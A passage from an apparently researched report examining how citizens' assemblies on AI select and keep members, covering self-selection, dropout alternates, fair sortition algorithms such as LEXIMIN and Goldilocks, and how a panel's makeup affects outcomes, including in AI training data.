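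The members were also alike in ways the organizers did not try to balance. Very few were unemployed, most lived in households with enough money or more than enough, and they voted regularly. The organizers present the voting record as a sign of the assembly's democratic roots, but it also suggests that the assembly included few people who rarely vote.

### Whether people unfamiliar with AI stayed away

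The Swiss organizers suspected that the technical subject had discouraged some people who did not feel familiar enough with AI. Their survey neither confirms nor rules this out. Of the 734 respondents, 53% said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI, but such people could still have been underrepresented. If people familiar with AI had been twice as likely to answer, they would have made up only about 31% of those invited, compared with 47% of respondents. The questionnaire was also online, which made it difficult for people who don't use the internet to volunteer, even though they were invited by post.

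Of the 734 respondents, 37% felt positive about AI and its impact on society, 30% were neutral and 31% felt negative. The report doesn't give these figures for the 177 volunteers or the 40 members, but the organizers should be able to work them out, since everyone in both groups had filled in the same questionnaire. The comparison would show whether enthusiasts, or people who were especially worried, were more willing to give up two weekends. On average, members reported a more favorable view of AI at the end. Knowing whether they were already more favorable than other respondents at the start would help in interpreting the assembly's effect.

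The sender of an invitation may affect who accepts it. In the survey, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, and 10% had high trust in technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These people had just answered a letter from a university, so they may trust universities more than their neighbors do. If an AI company had sent the same letter to the same addresses, a different group of people would probably have volunteered.

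### Two assemblies on AI in public services

Snohomish County, near Seattle, has over 870,000 residents and held its assembly in May and June 2026 to advise the county council on the government's use of AI. According to the organizers' account in National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, they sent 15,000 letters to random addresses and used a software tool called Panel to draw a representative sample from the replies. Jillian Youngblood, who directs the league's Civic Genius program, said in *A New Way to Hear from the Public* that the addresses came from the voter file and tax records. If the tax records cover mainly property owners, a tenant who is not registered to vote could be missing from both lists.

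The organizers also hand-delivered about 250 letters, less than 2% of the total, to social service organizations and direct care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. This sensibly gives people outside a sampling frame some chance of taking part, but it isn't a random draw because it depends on which services a person uses and who passes on the letter. Judging whether the letters worked would require knowing how many led to a volunteer and how many of those volunteers got a seat.

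The county's assembly did not require members to know about AI. Youngblood said some weren't sure what a large language model was, while others worked with AI professionally. To address this gap in knowledge, the organizers had experts teach the group on the first weekend. Anthropic, in 2023, instead screened out people who had not followed the subject. KNKX reported a wide range of opinions among the members, including one who was "very against AI" and a software engineer who used it every day. That range does not show that the group was balanced, and the organizers' published list of traits (age, gender, race or ethnicity, and geography) does not include attitudes to AI.

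The organizers selected 40 people, but only 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations. The assembly lost more than a quarter of its members, most of them before it began. A later event announcement, New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, still describes 40 residents deliberating over three weekends.

Those losses could have changed a result. A recommendation needed 80% support to pass, or 24 votes if all 29 members voted. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace an entire department or type of job, received 79%, which corresponds to 23 votes. With 40 members voting, it would have needed 32 votes and would have passed if nine of the 11 missing people had supported it. Nobody knows how they would have voted, but if people with insecure jobs were more likely to drop out, the missing members may have cared about this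 proposal more than most.

Some people who stayed had trouble getting their main concern onto the agenda. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental impact of data centers. Youngblood replied that they had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county controls directly. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations on their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them to the final report as an appendix.

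In Germany, the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia convened an assembly on how digital technology and AI could support people in old age, including those who are ill or need care. It met on eight days between April and June 2026. According to *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI*, organizers invited 5,000 residents aged 16 and over to fill 80 seats. They balanced the group on age, gender, origin, community size and education. The parliament had also asked for a selection process that took account of living situations, such as shift work or single parenthood.

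The table compares the three assemblies. For details marked with a dash, readers would need the organizers' full records.

| | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Snohomish County, 2026 | North Rhine-Westphalia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 7,000 | 15,000 by post, about 250 by hand | 5,000 |
| Willing and available | 177 | — | — |
| Seats | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Invitations per seat | 175 | About 380 | About 63 |
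| Still present at the end | At least 39 | 29 | — |
| Traits balanced | Canton, sex, age, education, political position | Age, gender, race or ethnicity, geography | Age, gender, origin, community size, education |
| Time required | Four days | Three weekends | Eight days |

The German organizers sent far fewer invitations per seat. At least 1.6% of the people they invited must have accepted for the assembly to fill its 80 seats. At Switzerland's rate of 2.5%, they would have had about 126 volunteers. It is hard to balance a group on five traits while turning away only a third of the volunteers. The number of volunteers is therefore as important as the final list of members, because it shows how much room the organizers had to correct for self-selection.

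### Quotas on attitudes

None of the three assemblies lists opinions about AI among the traits it balanced. Climate Assembly UK, which advised Parliament in 2020, did balance its members on how concerned they were about climate change, as well as on demographic traits.

For *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies*, Yuille, Broad and colleagues (2026) selected 40 people in the UK by lottery to broadly reflect the public on climate concern, political views, age, gender, ethnicity, disability, occupation, and whether they lived in a rural or urban area. The panel met in eight blocks over two years. At the end, 84% of members conditionally supported cutting the country's energy demand by at least 37% between 2025 and 2050, and the other 16% thought this gave demand reduction too large a role.

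Yuille and colleagues balanced the panel on climate concern as well as demographic traits, which makes it harder to attribute that result to most members already being worried about the climate. But unconcerned people who are willing to spend two years on a climate panel may still differ from unconcerned people who aren't.

To use an attitude quota for AI, organizers would ask each volunteer how they felt about AI and compare the answers with a survey of the population. If they used the Swiss responses as a benchmark, an assembly of 40 would have about 15 members who felt positive about AI, 12 neutral, 12 negative and one with no opinion. A general survey whose invitation did not mention AI would be a better benchmark, because the Swiss respondents had chosen to answer a letter about AI.

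Attitudes are harder to balance than age or region. Census offices don't record them, and a volunteer who guesses that skeptics are scarce can claim to be one. A single question can also group together people who worry about different things. In the Swiss survey, 81% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses of AI, 59% about job losses and 50% about biased or unfair decisions. An assembly could include the right number of worried members but almost nobody whose main worry was job losses. Organizers could ask about two or three specific attitudes, but every extra quota requires more volunteers.

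Despite these problems, an attitude quota may be worth trying for panels on AI. In Kalayci and colleagues' simulated climate panels, it reduced a mismatch in opinion that demographic quotas had missed.

### Who drops out after selection

Months can pass between selecting an assembly and holding its first meeting. Some members withdraw during that time, and others do not appear on the first day. Assos and colleagues collected records from three assemblies in the United States and 22 in Canada to find out who these missing members were.

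Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out at substantially higher rates. Most of these patterns appeared in both countries, where different organizations ran the assemblies. The exact size of the gaps is less certain because not every assembly recorded every trait, and the researchers had to combine age brackets that did not quite match. They also inferred some Canadian members' incomes from how many flights each person took a year.

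Assos and colleagues suggest that many people drop out because of an unexpected problem, such as illness, a last-minute work commitment, or childcare or transportation that falls through. People with less money may find these problems harder to solve. This is plausible, but the records mainly show who dropped out, not why.

Dropouts can leave an assembly short of its quotas even if the original selection met them. Suppose an assembly has 10 renters and 30 homeowners, with a quota of 9 to 11 renters. If 30% of the renters and 10% of the homeowners drop out, 7 renters and 27 homeowners remain. The renters' share falls from 25% to 21%, and the assembly no longer meets its quota.

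### Choosing alternates in advance

Many organizers appoint alternates to replace members who drop out. Organizers have to choose alternates before they know who will drop out, because the first morning of a multi-day assembly is too late to recruit someone. Some select a duplicate panel in the same way as the original and pay its members to attend the first day. Others appoint extra members from groups whose members have often dropped out in the past.

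Assos and colleagues developed a method that uses past dropouts to choose a smaller set of alternates. It begins by estimating each member's risk of dropping out. If $\rho_i$ is the risk for member $i$, then

$$\rho_i = \beta_0 \times \beta_{\text{age}(i)} \times \beta_{\text{housing}(i)} \times \cdots$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and each of the other factors depends on one of the member's traits. The researchers choose the values that make the dropouts in past assemblies as likely as possible, a technique called maximum likelihood estimation. Suppose the baseline is 0.4, the age factor is 0.9 for young people and 0.5 for older people, and the housing factor is 0.8 for renters and 0.5 for owners. A young renter's risk of dropping out is then 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 29%, and an older homeowner's is 10%.

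The researchers then simulate who might drop out. A computer flips a weighted coin for each member, so a person with a 29% risk drops out in about 29% of the simulations. An assembly of 40 could lose more than a trillion different combinations of members, too many to check, so the researchers run 300 simulations instead.

They then measure how well a set of alternates could repair each simulated assembly. The best replacements are those that bring the assembly closest to its quotas, without making it larger than it was originally. If group $g$ has $n_g$ members after the replacements, and its quota runs from $l_g$ to $u_g$, the assembly's total deviation is

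$$\sum_g \frac{\max(0,\; l_g - n_g,\; n_g - u_g)}{u_g}$$

A group within its quota adds nothing to the deviation. If there were 7 renters and a quota of 9 to 11, the renters would add 2/11, or about 0.18. Optimization software then finds the set of alternates with the lowest average deviation across the simulations. On the first day, organizers see who is missing and call on the alternates who best restore the quotas.

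Assos and colleagues also considered a simpler score that records only whether the assembly meets all its quotas. They proved that with this score, even tiny errors in the estimated dropout risks can lead to an almost useless set of alternates. For example, if one group never drops out and another occasionally does, confusing the two could fill the list with alternates from the wrong group. With the deviation score, the harm from an error grows only in proportion to its size.

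The researchers compared their method with a duplicate panel, scaled down when there were fewer alternates than members. They first treated their estimated dropout risks as correct and simulated dropouts from the three US assemblies. With half as many alternates as members, the new method did as well as if organizers could have picked replacements from all the remaining volunteers after seeing who had left. An assembly of 40 would therefore need to pay 20 alternates instead of 40. The duplicate panel did consistently worse with the same number of alternates. It copies the makeup of the whole panel, so many of its places go to people from groups that rarely drop out.

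This test favors the new method, since real organizers don't know the true risks. The researchers also ran a harder test. They estimated the dropout risks for each US assembly from the other two, then looked at who had actually dropped out. The predictions were accurate for only one of the three assemblies, where the new method seemed to perform best. In the other two, a version that gave every member the same risk did better, though one of them had only a single dropout and so provides little evidence either way. For most numbers of alternates, the duplicate-panel approach and a simpler method that replaced the riskiest members one by one ended up furthest from the quotas.

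The version that assumes equal dropout risks may be the most useful for organizers without good records, because it doesn't require predicting who will drop out. It still chooses alternates whose combinations of traits can fill many different gaps.

Better records could improve the predictions. Assos and colleagues could train their models on only seven of the 25 assemblies because organizers had not all recorded the same traits. They had no data on how far members lived from the venue, which organizers believe affects dropout, or on practical problems such as emails that went to spam. In two of the US assemblies, a fairly large number of people declined or did not respond when told that they had been selected. The researchers left them out when estimating the risks because the recruitment process might have been at fault.

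The method also assumes that members drop out independently, because they are unlikely to know each other. But a snowstorm or a rail strike could keep away everyone from one part of a region, including any alternates who live there.

Even if the method predicts every dropout correctly, it matches alternates only on recorded traits. If a young renter drops out because a babysitter cancels, a young renter without children can restore the age and housing quotas, but the assembly still loses a parent who has no backup childcare. The method also chooses alternates without a lottery, which raises questions about fairness to the other volunteers.

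### What pay, childcare and travel support can change

Support aims to keep the original members, whereas alternates replace those who leave. Assos and colleagues note that assemblies usually pay their members and cover travel to in-person meetings. Snohomish County's assembly provided childcare and paid $500 for about 40 hours, or about $12.50 an hour. That rate is similar to what the Collective Dialogues team paid its online participants but less than Washington's minimum wage.

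Guenther told KNKX that the assembly was much more representative than traditional public meetings, which usually offer neither pay nor childcare. This may well be true, but the organizers also sent random invitations and balanced the group on demographic traits, so the comparison can't show how much such support contributed. Even with the support, 11 of the 40 people selected dropped out. In the records from the United States and Canada, people with fewer resources dropped out more often even though assemblies usually pay. This suggests that the usual payments don't remove the gap, though it might have been wider without them.

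Some obstacles have little to do with the size of the payment. The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026) compares the Snohomish assembly to jury duty that is "completely voluntary." People who don't control their own schedules have less protection when service is voluntary. Arizona employers could not fire people for serving on a jury, but an invitation to a voluntary assembly does not by itself oblige an employer to give anyone the weekend off. Organizers could hold some sessions on weekdays, write to employers, or let members join some meetings online, as the assembly in North Rhine-Westphalia did.

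A mailing as large as Snohomish County's would let organizers test how support affects participation. They could offer $500 in 7,500 randomly chosen letters and $1,000 in the other 7,500. If 2% of the first group and 3% of the second volunteered, the groups would produce 150 and 225 volunteers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing the two sets of volunteers by age, income and family situation would show whether the extra money had brought in people who were otherwise missing or just more of the usual volunteers. The organizers could test childcare and travel support in the same way, and follow the members to see who stayed until the end.

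## What selection algorithms can and cannot correct

After invitations go out, organizers must decide which volunteers get a seat. Flanigan and Volić (2026) write in *The New Mathematics of Democracy* that this problem has more mature solutions than any other mathematical question about assemblies. Since 2020, computer scientists have developed several algorithms for drawing a panel that meets quotas. These algorithms can make up for a group's reluctance to volunteer if some of its members do volunteer and resemble those who don't.

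### Giving everyone the same chance

Ideally, everyone in a population of $n$ people would have the same chance, $k/n$, of serving on a panel with $k$ seats. For a 40-person panel in a town of 100,000, that chance is 1 in 2,500. Organizers could achieve this by drawing names at random from the whole population if everyone they picked agreed to serve. On average, every group would then get seats in proportion to its size, including groups that nobody thought to record.

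In practice, typically only 2% to 5% of people accept an invitation, and some are much more willing than others. Let $q_i$ be the probability that person $i$ volunteers if invited, and $\pi_i$ the probability that the organizers then pick that person from the pool. If they send $L$ letters to randomly chosen people, the person's overall chance of serving is

$$\frac{L}{n} \times q_i \times \pi_i$$

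This equals $k/n$ when $\pi_i = k/(L q_i)$. Organizers should therefore pick volunteers with probabilities proportional to $1/q_i$, so that someone half as likely to volunteer is twice as likely to be picked once they do. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, developed an algorithm that does this while keeping each quota group near its proportional share.

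Suppose the town invites 10,000 residents. Half of them know AI well and volunteer at 4%, while the other half don't and volunteer at 1%. The pool contains 200 people from the first half and 50 from the second. A plain lottery would give each volunteer a 16% chance and produce, on average, 32 members who know AI well and 8 who don't. With quotas of 20 and 20, volunteers who know AI well have a 10% chance and the others have a 40% chance. Since 4% × 10% and 1% × 40% both equal 0.4%, every invited person has the same chance of serving. The town invites one resident in ten, so each resident's chance is 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500.

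### What the method needs, and how it did on real data

The guarantee requires everyone to have some chance of volunteering, however small. The organizers must also know each volunteer's $q$ and send enough letters. Flanigan and colleagues judge whether there are enough letters by multiplying their number by the lowest $q$ in the population and dividing by the number of seats. In the town, this gives 1% × 10,000 / 40, so there would be 2.5 volunteers per seat even if everyone were as reluctant as the less willing half. When this ratio is high, nobody's overall chance falls far below $k/n$, and the algorithm can meet tighter quotas. If the pool is too lopsided, the algorithm may fail to produce a panel.

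Organizers can't observe $q$ directly, because they know the traits of volunteers but not of people who ignored the letter. Flanigan and colleagues estimate it by comparing the volunteers with a general survey of the population and using the overall response rate. They assume that $q$ depends only on recorded traits, and that each trait multiplies a baseline rate by a fixed factor. Assos and colleagues later used the same kind of formula to predict dropouts.

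Flanigan and colleagues tested the method on Climate Assembly UK. The organizers had written to 30,000 households with an estimated 60,000 eligible people, and 1,715 volunteered for 110 seats. Highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to volunteer. On average, 2.9% of eligible people volunteered, but the least willing kind of person in the pool volunteered at an estimated rate of 0.78%. The algorithm's panels gave each group, on average, a number of seats within one of its proportional share, and no panel it could draw was off by more than five seats for any group.

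The researchers then simulated a population of 60 million and compared their method with the one the organizers were using, which filled the panel one person at a time while trying to avoid breaking a quota. The new method gave everyone close to the ideal chance of selection. With the older method, chances ranged from less than half the ideal to 1.3 times the ideal. It did not sufficiently raise the chances of people who belonged to several groups reluctant to volunteer. However, the simulation treated the estimated volunteering rates as correct, so it tests the draw but provides little evidence about the accuracy of those estimates.

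The main analysis also left out one of the assembly's quota traits, concern about climate change. People who were "not at all concerned" were due 6.5 of the 110 seats, but only four had volunteered. Even an algorithm that picked all four would have left the group two or three seats short. At the same response rate, the organizers would have had to reach almost 100,000 people to get enough of these volunteers to fill the seats, even if all of the volunteers served.

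### When weighting has nothing to work with

Suppose the town adds a screening question that removes everyone who doesn't know AI well. Their $q$ falls to zero, so $1/q$ is undefined and none of them remain to be given extra weight. If the organizers keep the quota of 20 for this half of the population, no panel can meet it. If they drop the quota, invited people who know AI well have a 0.8% chance of serving and the rest have none. People who failed Anthropic's 2023 familiarity screen likewise had no chance of being selected.

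A less obvious failure occurs when volunteers differ from the people in their own group who don't volunteer. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 invited people who don't know AI well also distrust technology companies, and only 0.2% of them volunteer, compared with 1.2% of the other 4,000. The pool still contains 50 people from this group, 2 who distrust the companies and 48 who don't. Each has a 40% chance of a seat, so the distrustful people get an average of 0.8 of the group's 20 seats, when their proportional share would be 4. The panel meets its quotas exactly, and the recorded data would not show the problem.

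Organizers could fix this by asking volunteers about trust and estimating separate rates, but some other difference could remain. Some people would also never volunteer. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee these people any chance of selection, although someone who would always accept still gets a chance of roughly $k/n$.

### Raising the lowest chance first

Many organizers use LEXIMIN, an algorithm that doesn't require an estimate of $q$. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to find the fairest way to randomize among panels that meet all the quotas. LEXIMIN first maximizes the lowest chance any volunteer has of being selected. It then maximizes the second-lowest chance without reducing the lowest, and so on.

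There are too many possible panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few and calculates the best odds for drawing each one. It then searches for another panel that would make the volunteers' chances of selection fairer, adds it and recalculates the odds. It repeats this until no new panel would help, then draws one panel at random from the list using the final odds.

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, the older algorithm of the Sortition Foundation, a British organization that recruits assemblies. They used data from ten assemblies in Europe and North America. The table shows four of these, including the one with the smallest improvement (last row).

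| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance with LEGACY | Lowest chance with LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | At most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 250 | 20 | 8.0% | At most 0.17% | 4.0% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | At most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | At most 14.9% | 20.0% |

In the median assembly, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance of selection under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN. In nine of the assemblies, LEXIMIN reduced the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same chance, by 5 to 16 percentage points.

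The volunteers whom LEGACY almost never picked tended to have many traits that were overrepresented in the pool. In the median assembly, their chance of selection was less than a hundredth of the average. Their higher rate of volunteering does not make this fair, because to offset such low odds they would have had to volunteer over 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible when the average rate is 2% or more.

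LEXIMIN therefore mainly solved a problem of fairness among volunteers. It corrects for self-selection only as far as the quotas require. In the town, LEXIMIN with quotas of 20 and 20 would produce the same 10% and 40% chances as weighting by $1/q$. With no quotas, it would give all 250 volunteers a 16% chance. An invited person who knew AI well would then have a 0.64% chance of serving, four times that of someone who didn't.

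LEXIMIN also makes a random draw easy for outsiders to check. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers helped the organizers turn its odds into a numbered list of 1,000 panels. Lottery machines then picked three digits in public to select one. Before the draw, volunteers could count how many of the panels they were on. Someone on 80 of them had an 8% chance of being selected.

### Tight quotas and equal chances

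Loosening a quota usually lets LEXIMIN make the volunteers' chances more equal. If the town allows between 18 and 22 members from each half, LEXIMIN will always choose 22 people who know AI well and 18 who don't, because this raises the lowest chance among volunteers from 10% to 11%. The chance for volunteers who don't know AI well falls from 40% to 36%. But among all the people invited, the two halves' chances, which had been equal, are now 0.44% for those who know AI well and 0.36% for those who don't. The algorithm will use the full range in favor of the group that volunteers more, even though organizers may regard 18 to 22 as harmless rounding around 20.

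Tight quotas can also make some people's chances extremely unequal when several traits interact. In an example adapted from Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, 100 people volunteer for 20 seats. Half of the seats must go to graduates and half to people who are enthusiastic about AI; the rest are for non-graduates and skeptics. The pool contains:

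- 49 graduate enthusiasts
- 25 graduate skeptics
- 25 non-graduate enthusiasts
- 1 non-graduate skeptic

Any panel that meets these quotas must have as many graduate enthusiasts as non-graduate skeptics. There is only one non-graduate skeptic, so at most one of the 49 graduate enthusiasts can get a seat. LEXIMIN would always choose the non-graduate skeptic, to raise the graduate enthusiasts' chances as far as possible, to about 2% each. Giving the skeptic a 50% chance instead would halve the graduate enthusiasts' chances. No algorithm can avoid this conflict, and only more volunteers or looser quotas would ease it.

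### Lying to get a seat

Organizers often rely on volunteers to report their own traits, and quotas give people a reason to lie. If one of the 49 graduate enthusiasts claims to be a non-graduate skeptic, the pool appears to contain two. LEXIMIN will then put both on every panel, raising the liar's chance of selection from 2% to 100%.

Baharav and Flanigan explain that LEXIMIN is vulnerable because it raises low chances without regard to how high the others become. A method called Minimax does the reverse by making the highest chance as low as possible. This leaves little to gain from lying, but it often gives many volunteers no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan's own method, Goldilocks, tries to avoid both extremes by minimizing

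$$\frac{\text{highest chance}}{\text{average chance}} + \frac{\text{average chance}}{\text{lowest chance}}$$

Suppose the average chance is 8%. One lottery has chances between 4% and 40% and scores 5 + 2 = 7. Another has chances between 2% and 16% and scores 2 + 4 = 6. LEXIMIN would choose the first lottery because its lowest chance is higher, and Goldilocks would choose the second because its score is lower. In data from real assemblies, Goldilocks usually came close to both LEXIMIN's lowest chance and Minimax's highest chance.

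There are proven limits on how much a group of liars can gain under Goldilocks, even if they know the algorithm and everyone else's traits. These limits are useful mainly when many volunteers share each combination of traits found in the pool. If the pool had only one non-graduate skeptic, Goldilocks would also choose that person every time, and a second person who falsely claimed the same traits would have about a 98% chance of being chosen.

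Even in a simple draw, volunteers can improve their chances by lying. If one of the town's 200 volunteers who know AI well claims not to, their chance of selection rises from 10% to 20/51, or about 39%. A larger pool reduces the gain. With twice as many volunteers in each group, the same lie would raise the chance from 5% to about 20%. No algorithm can detect the lie. Organizers can check an age or address against a document, but they have no such check for familiarity with AI or attitudes toward it.

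### Combinations of traits

Organizers can rarely set quotas on every combination of traits. Seven traits with three categories each produce 2,187 combinations, far more than an ordinary panel has seats. Organizers can add quotas for a few combinations they consider important, such as young women, but each extra quota makes a valid panel harder to find.

The choice of algorithm also affects which combinations appear. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) introduces MaxEntropy, which makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. It gives the same result as repeatedly drawing 40 volunteers at random until a panel meets the quotas, but it is much faster. In tests on data from 86 real assembly lotteries, it produced a panel for 78. The table compares it with the other methods. The table's first three rows are averages over 47 lotteries, and the last covers 39.

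| | LEGACY | LEXIMIN | Goldilocks | MaxEntropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance of any volunteer | 2.1% | 8.0% | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Highest chance of any volunteer | 87.6% | 97.5% | 95.8% | 90.9% |
| Gini coefficient (lower is more equal) | 0.505 | 0.441 | 0.443 | 0.478 |
| Variety of trait combinations (higher is more varied) | 0.908 | 0.823 | 0.830 | 0.914 |

MaxEntropy's panels contained more distinct combinations of traits than LEXIMIN's and were more likely to match the target for a trait that had no quota. But the volunteers it was least likely to select had less than half the chance of selection that LEXIMIN gave them. The low variety of LEXIMIN's panels seems to come from the short list of panels it draws from, not from its goal of equal chances. When de Azevedo and Gölz aimed for LEXIMIN's chances but spread the draw over as many panels as possible, the variety score rose from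 0.823 to 0.910. But this combined method is slow and worked on only 48 of the 86 lotteries. De Azevedo and Gölz also proved that, under certain assumptions, MaxEntropy limits the gains from lying as well as any algorithm can.

More variety doesn't guarantee that each combination of traits gets its fair share of seats. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024) defines a fair share without listing the groups in advance. It places people with similar traits close together on a map and measures how well a panel represents someone by their distance from its nearest member, or from its second or third nearest. Any 10% of the population is entitled to 4 seats on a panel of 40. The panel falls short if some group could fill its share of seats with people who would represent everyone in the group better than the current panel does.

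Ebadian and Micha's algorithm expands circles around people on the map until one contains 1/$k$ of the population, or 2,500 people in the town. It reserves a seat for someone in that circle, then repeats the process with the remaining people. Everyone has an equal chance of serving, and no group could use its share of the seats to bring all its members more than six times closer to their representatives. They also proved that no algorithm that gives everyone an equal chance can guarantee a factor below two.

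A factor of six is a loose guarantee. Someone also has to design the map and decide, for example, whether a 20-year age gap separates people more than a university degree does. The proof also assumes that organizers draw directly from the population and that everyone selected serves.

### Choosing which towns to invite from

People's chances of being selected can become unequal even before the invitation letters go out. In Germany, municipalities keep the population registers, so organizers have to ask each one for access. Gölz, Maly and colleagues worked on this problem with German organizers in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), using the national assembly on nutrition as their example. The organizers wanted to send 20,000 letters to at most 80 municipalities while giving every resident the same chance of an invitation.

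Survey researchers often give everyone an equal chance of being contacted by choosing places with probabilities proportional to their populations and then contacting the same number of people in each, which here would be 250. But many municipalities don't want to release the names of more than about 10% of their residents, so a village of 500 might allow only 50 letters. To keep its residents' chances equal to everyone else's, organizers would have to choose the village five times as often.

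Earlier assemblies had met some of the conditions only approximately. Gölz and colleagues developed algorithms that meet all of them at once by adjusting how often each municipality is chosen and how many letters it gets. One algorithm also aims to ensure that a larger chosen municipality never gets fewer letters than a smaller one. Everyone has the same chance of getting a letter before the organizers draw the list of municipalities, but once they have drawn it, residents of most municipalities still have no chance.

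The United States and the UK have no population register, so organizers use postal address lists. These lists are simpler to sample from, but they underrepresent some groups, including rural, Hispanic, and non-English-speaking households.

### How far a panel's choice can fall short

A panel could also have the right makeup and still choose something the population likes less than another option. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, studied how bad this can get. They place people and policy options on the same map, so that each person prefers closer options. The best option for the population has the lowest total distance from everyone, and the panel chooses the one with the lowest total distance from its members. The distortion of a selection method is the worst possible value, over all maps, of

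$$\frac{\text{average total distance of the panels' choices}}{\text{total distance of the population's best option}}$$

In one example, ten people have three options, with total distances of 101, 39 and 49. A random panel of two chooses the first option 38% of the time, the second 40% and the third 22%. The average total distance is 64.6, or 1.66 times that of the best option.

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that if everyone has an equal chance of serving, the distortion is at most $3 - 2k/n$. For a small panel in a large population, this is almost 3. The limit is much better when there are few options. With $m$ options, a uniformly random panel comes within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of the best one, on average, if its size is at least a constant times

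$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{m}{\varepsilon}$$

Population size doesn't appear in this formula, which helps explain how a small panel can represent a whole country. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, going from 10 options to 100 raises the required panel size by only 50%. But a panel that writes rules for an AI model may have an enormous number of options. Anthropic's 2023 participants voted on 275 statements, which could be adopted in $2^{275}$ different combinations. By this formula, choosing among these would take about 42 times as many people as choosing among 10 options. That is a worst case, and many of the possible documents would be nearly identical.

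The result is also an average over possible panels. A single unlucky draw can do far worse, but Caragiannis and colleagues showed that Ebadian and Micha's algorithm limits how much worse, assuming that everyone selected agrees to serve and that the panel correctly identifies the option its members like best. Discussion could help members find that option, or a few confident speakers could lead them away from it.

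A larger panel can't correct for the exclusion of people who have no chance of serving. Suppose 60 of 100 people are at a distance of about 1 from each of two options, but slightly closer to the first. The other 40 are at a distance of 2 from the first option and 0 from the second. The total distance is about 140 for the first option and 60 for the second. If a screen excludes the 40, every panel will choose the first option, even if all 60 of the others serve, although its total distance from the population is about 2.3 times that of the second.

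### Drawing a panel from an opt-in sample

A developer that recruits through a survey company has volunteers but no list of the population. It also doesn't know anyone's $q$, which here would have to cover every step from joining the platform to taking the study. The 2020 method estimates $q$ from the volunteers' traits, a survey of the population and the overall response rate. A developer can get the first two, but the response rate is hard to define when the company posts a study online instead of sending a fixed number of letters.

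The correction can still work without the response rate, because multiplying everyone's $q$ by the same number leaves the relative weights unchanged. A developer could estimate those weights by comparing its volunteers with a good survey of the population, although knowing the response rate would probably make the estimates more reliable. Like ordinary survey weighting, this method cannot correct for the absence of people who never join a platform, because their $q$ is zero.

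The draw itself would transfer more easily. A developer could leave the invitation open for two weeks, collect several volunteers for each seat and draw the panel with LEXIMIN, Goldilocks or MaxEntropy, instead of filling its quotas first come, first served. It could publish an anonymized list of possible panels and hold the final draw in public. It could plan for dropouts by appointing alternates or choosing a panel that can absorb some losses, the approach of *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025). A developer that can afford to recruit in only 20 countries could choose them by a lottery like the German one, so that people elsewhere would at least have had a chance of being included.

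Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied LEXIMIN to AI training data in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They drew a panel of 145 from 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers for a public dataset, using quotas based on the US population for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The panel met every quota, but only 56 of its members were in the study's US group. The researchers had let raters from other countries fill the US quotas to get a larger pool. A married Protestant graduate in Britain can fill the same quotas as one in Ohio but hold different views on free speech or guns.

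Sana and colleagues then trained small language models on different sets of ratings and had GPT-5.2 judge the models' answers against the 75 principles from Anthropic's 2023 exercise. The model trained on the panel's ratings won 61.8% of comparisons with the model trained on everyone's ratings. It also won 57.6% of comparisons with a model trained on ratings from 230 people whom the dataset's creators had marked as a representative US sample. This suggests that choosing raters carefully can change a model's behavior.

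The experiment is weaker evidence that LEXIMIN made the model more representative of Americans. The researchers trained on only one panel, so another panel might have given a better or worse result. They also weighted panel members equally, whereas in the full dataset people who supplied more comparisons counted for more. And the 75 principles came from participants who passed the familiarity screen, so a model could score well without reflecting the views of anyone who failed it.

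A developer could mail the same invitation to a random sample of addresses, let people reply on paper or by phone, and compare these volunteers with its online pool to see which traits and opinions are scarcer online. The letters could also bring in some people who would never join a survey platform, so that the algorithm could select them.

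## Experiments on whether a panel's makeup changes its decisions and their acceptance

Excluding people changes a panel's norms only if they would have voted differently or would have changed how the others voted. Whether it changes the result also depends on how close the vote is. Suppose a panel leaves out 10% of the population, and support for a rule is 40 percentage points lower among them than among everyone else. If 80% of the panel supports the rule, support in the whole population is 76%, and the rule has a majority either way. If 53% of the panel supports it, support in the whole population is 49%, so the exclusion reverses the result.

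### Chance differences between Florida's jury pools

It is hard to learn how jurors' race affects verdicts by comparing juries with and without Black members, because lawyers help decide who serves. If prosecutors try hardest to remove Black candidates when they expect race to matter, juries with Black members will tend to hear cases where prosecutors expected it to matter less.

*The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2010) avoided this problem by studying the jury pool in Florida felony trials, where the pool's makeup varied by chance. In a county where 5% of eligible jurors are Black, for example, a pool of 25 people would have no Black members about 28% of the time, whatever the case was about.

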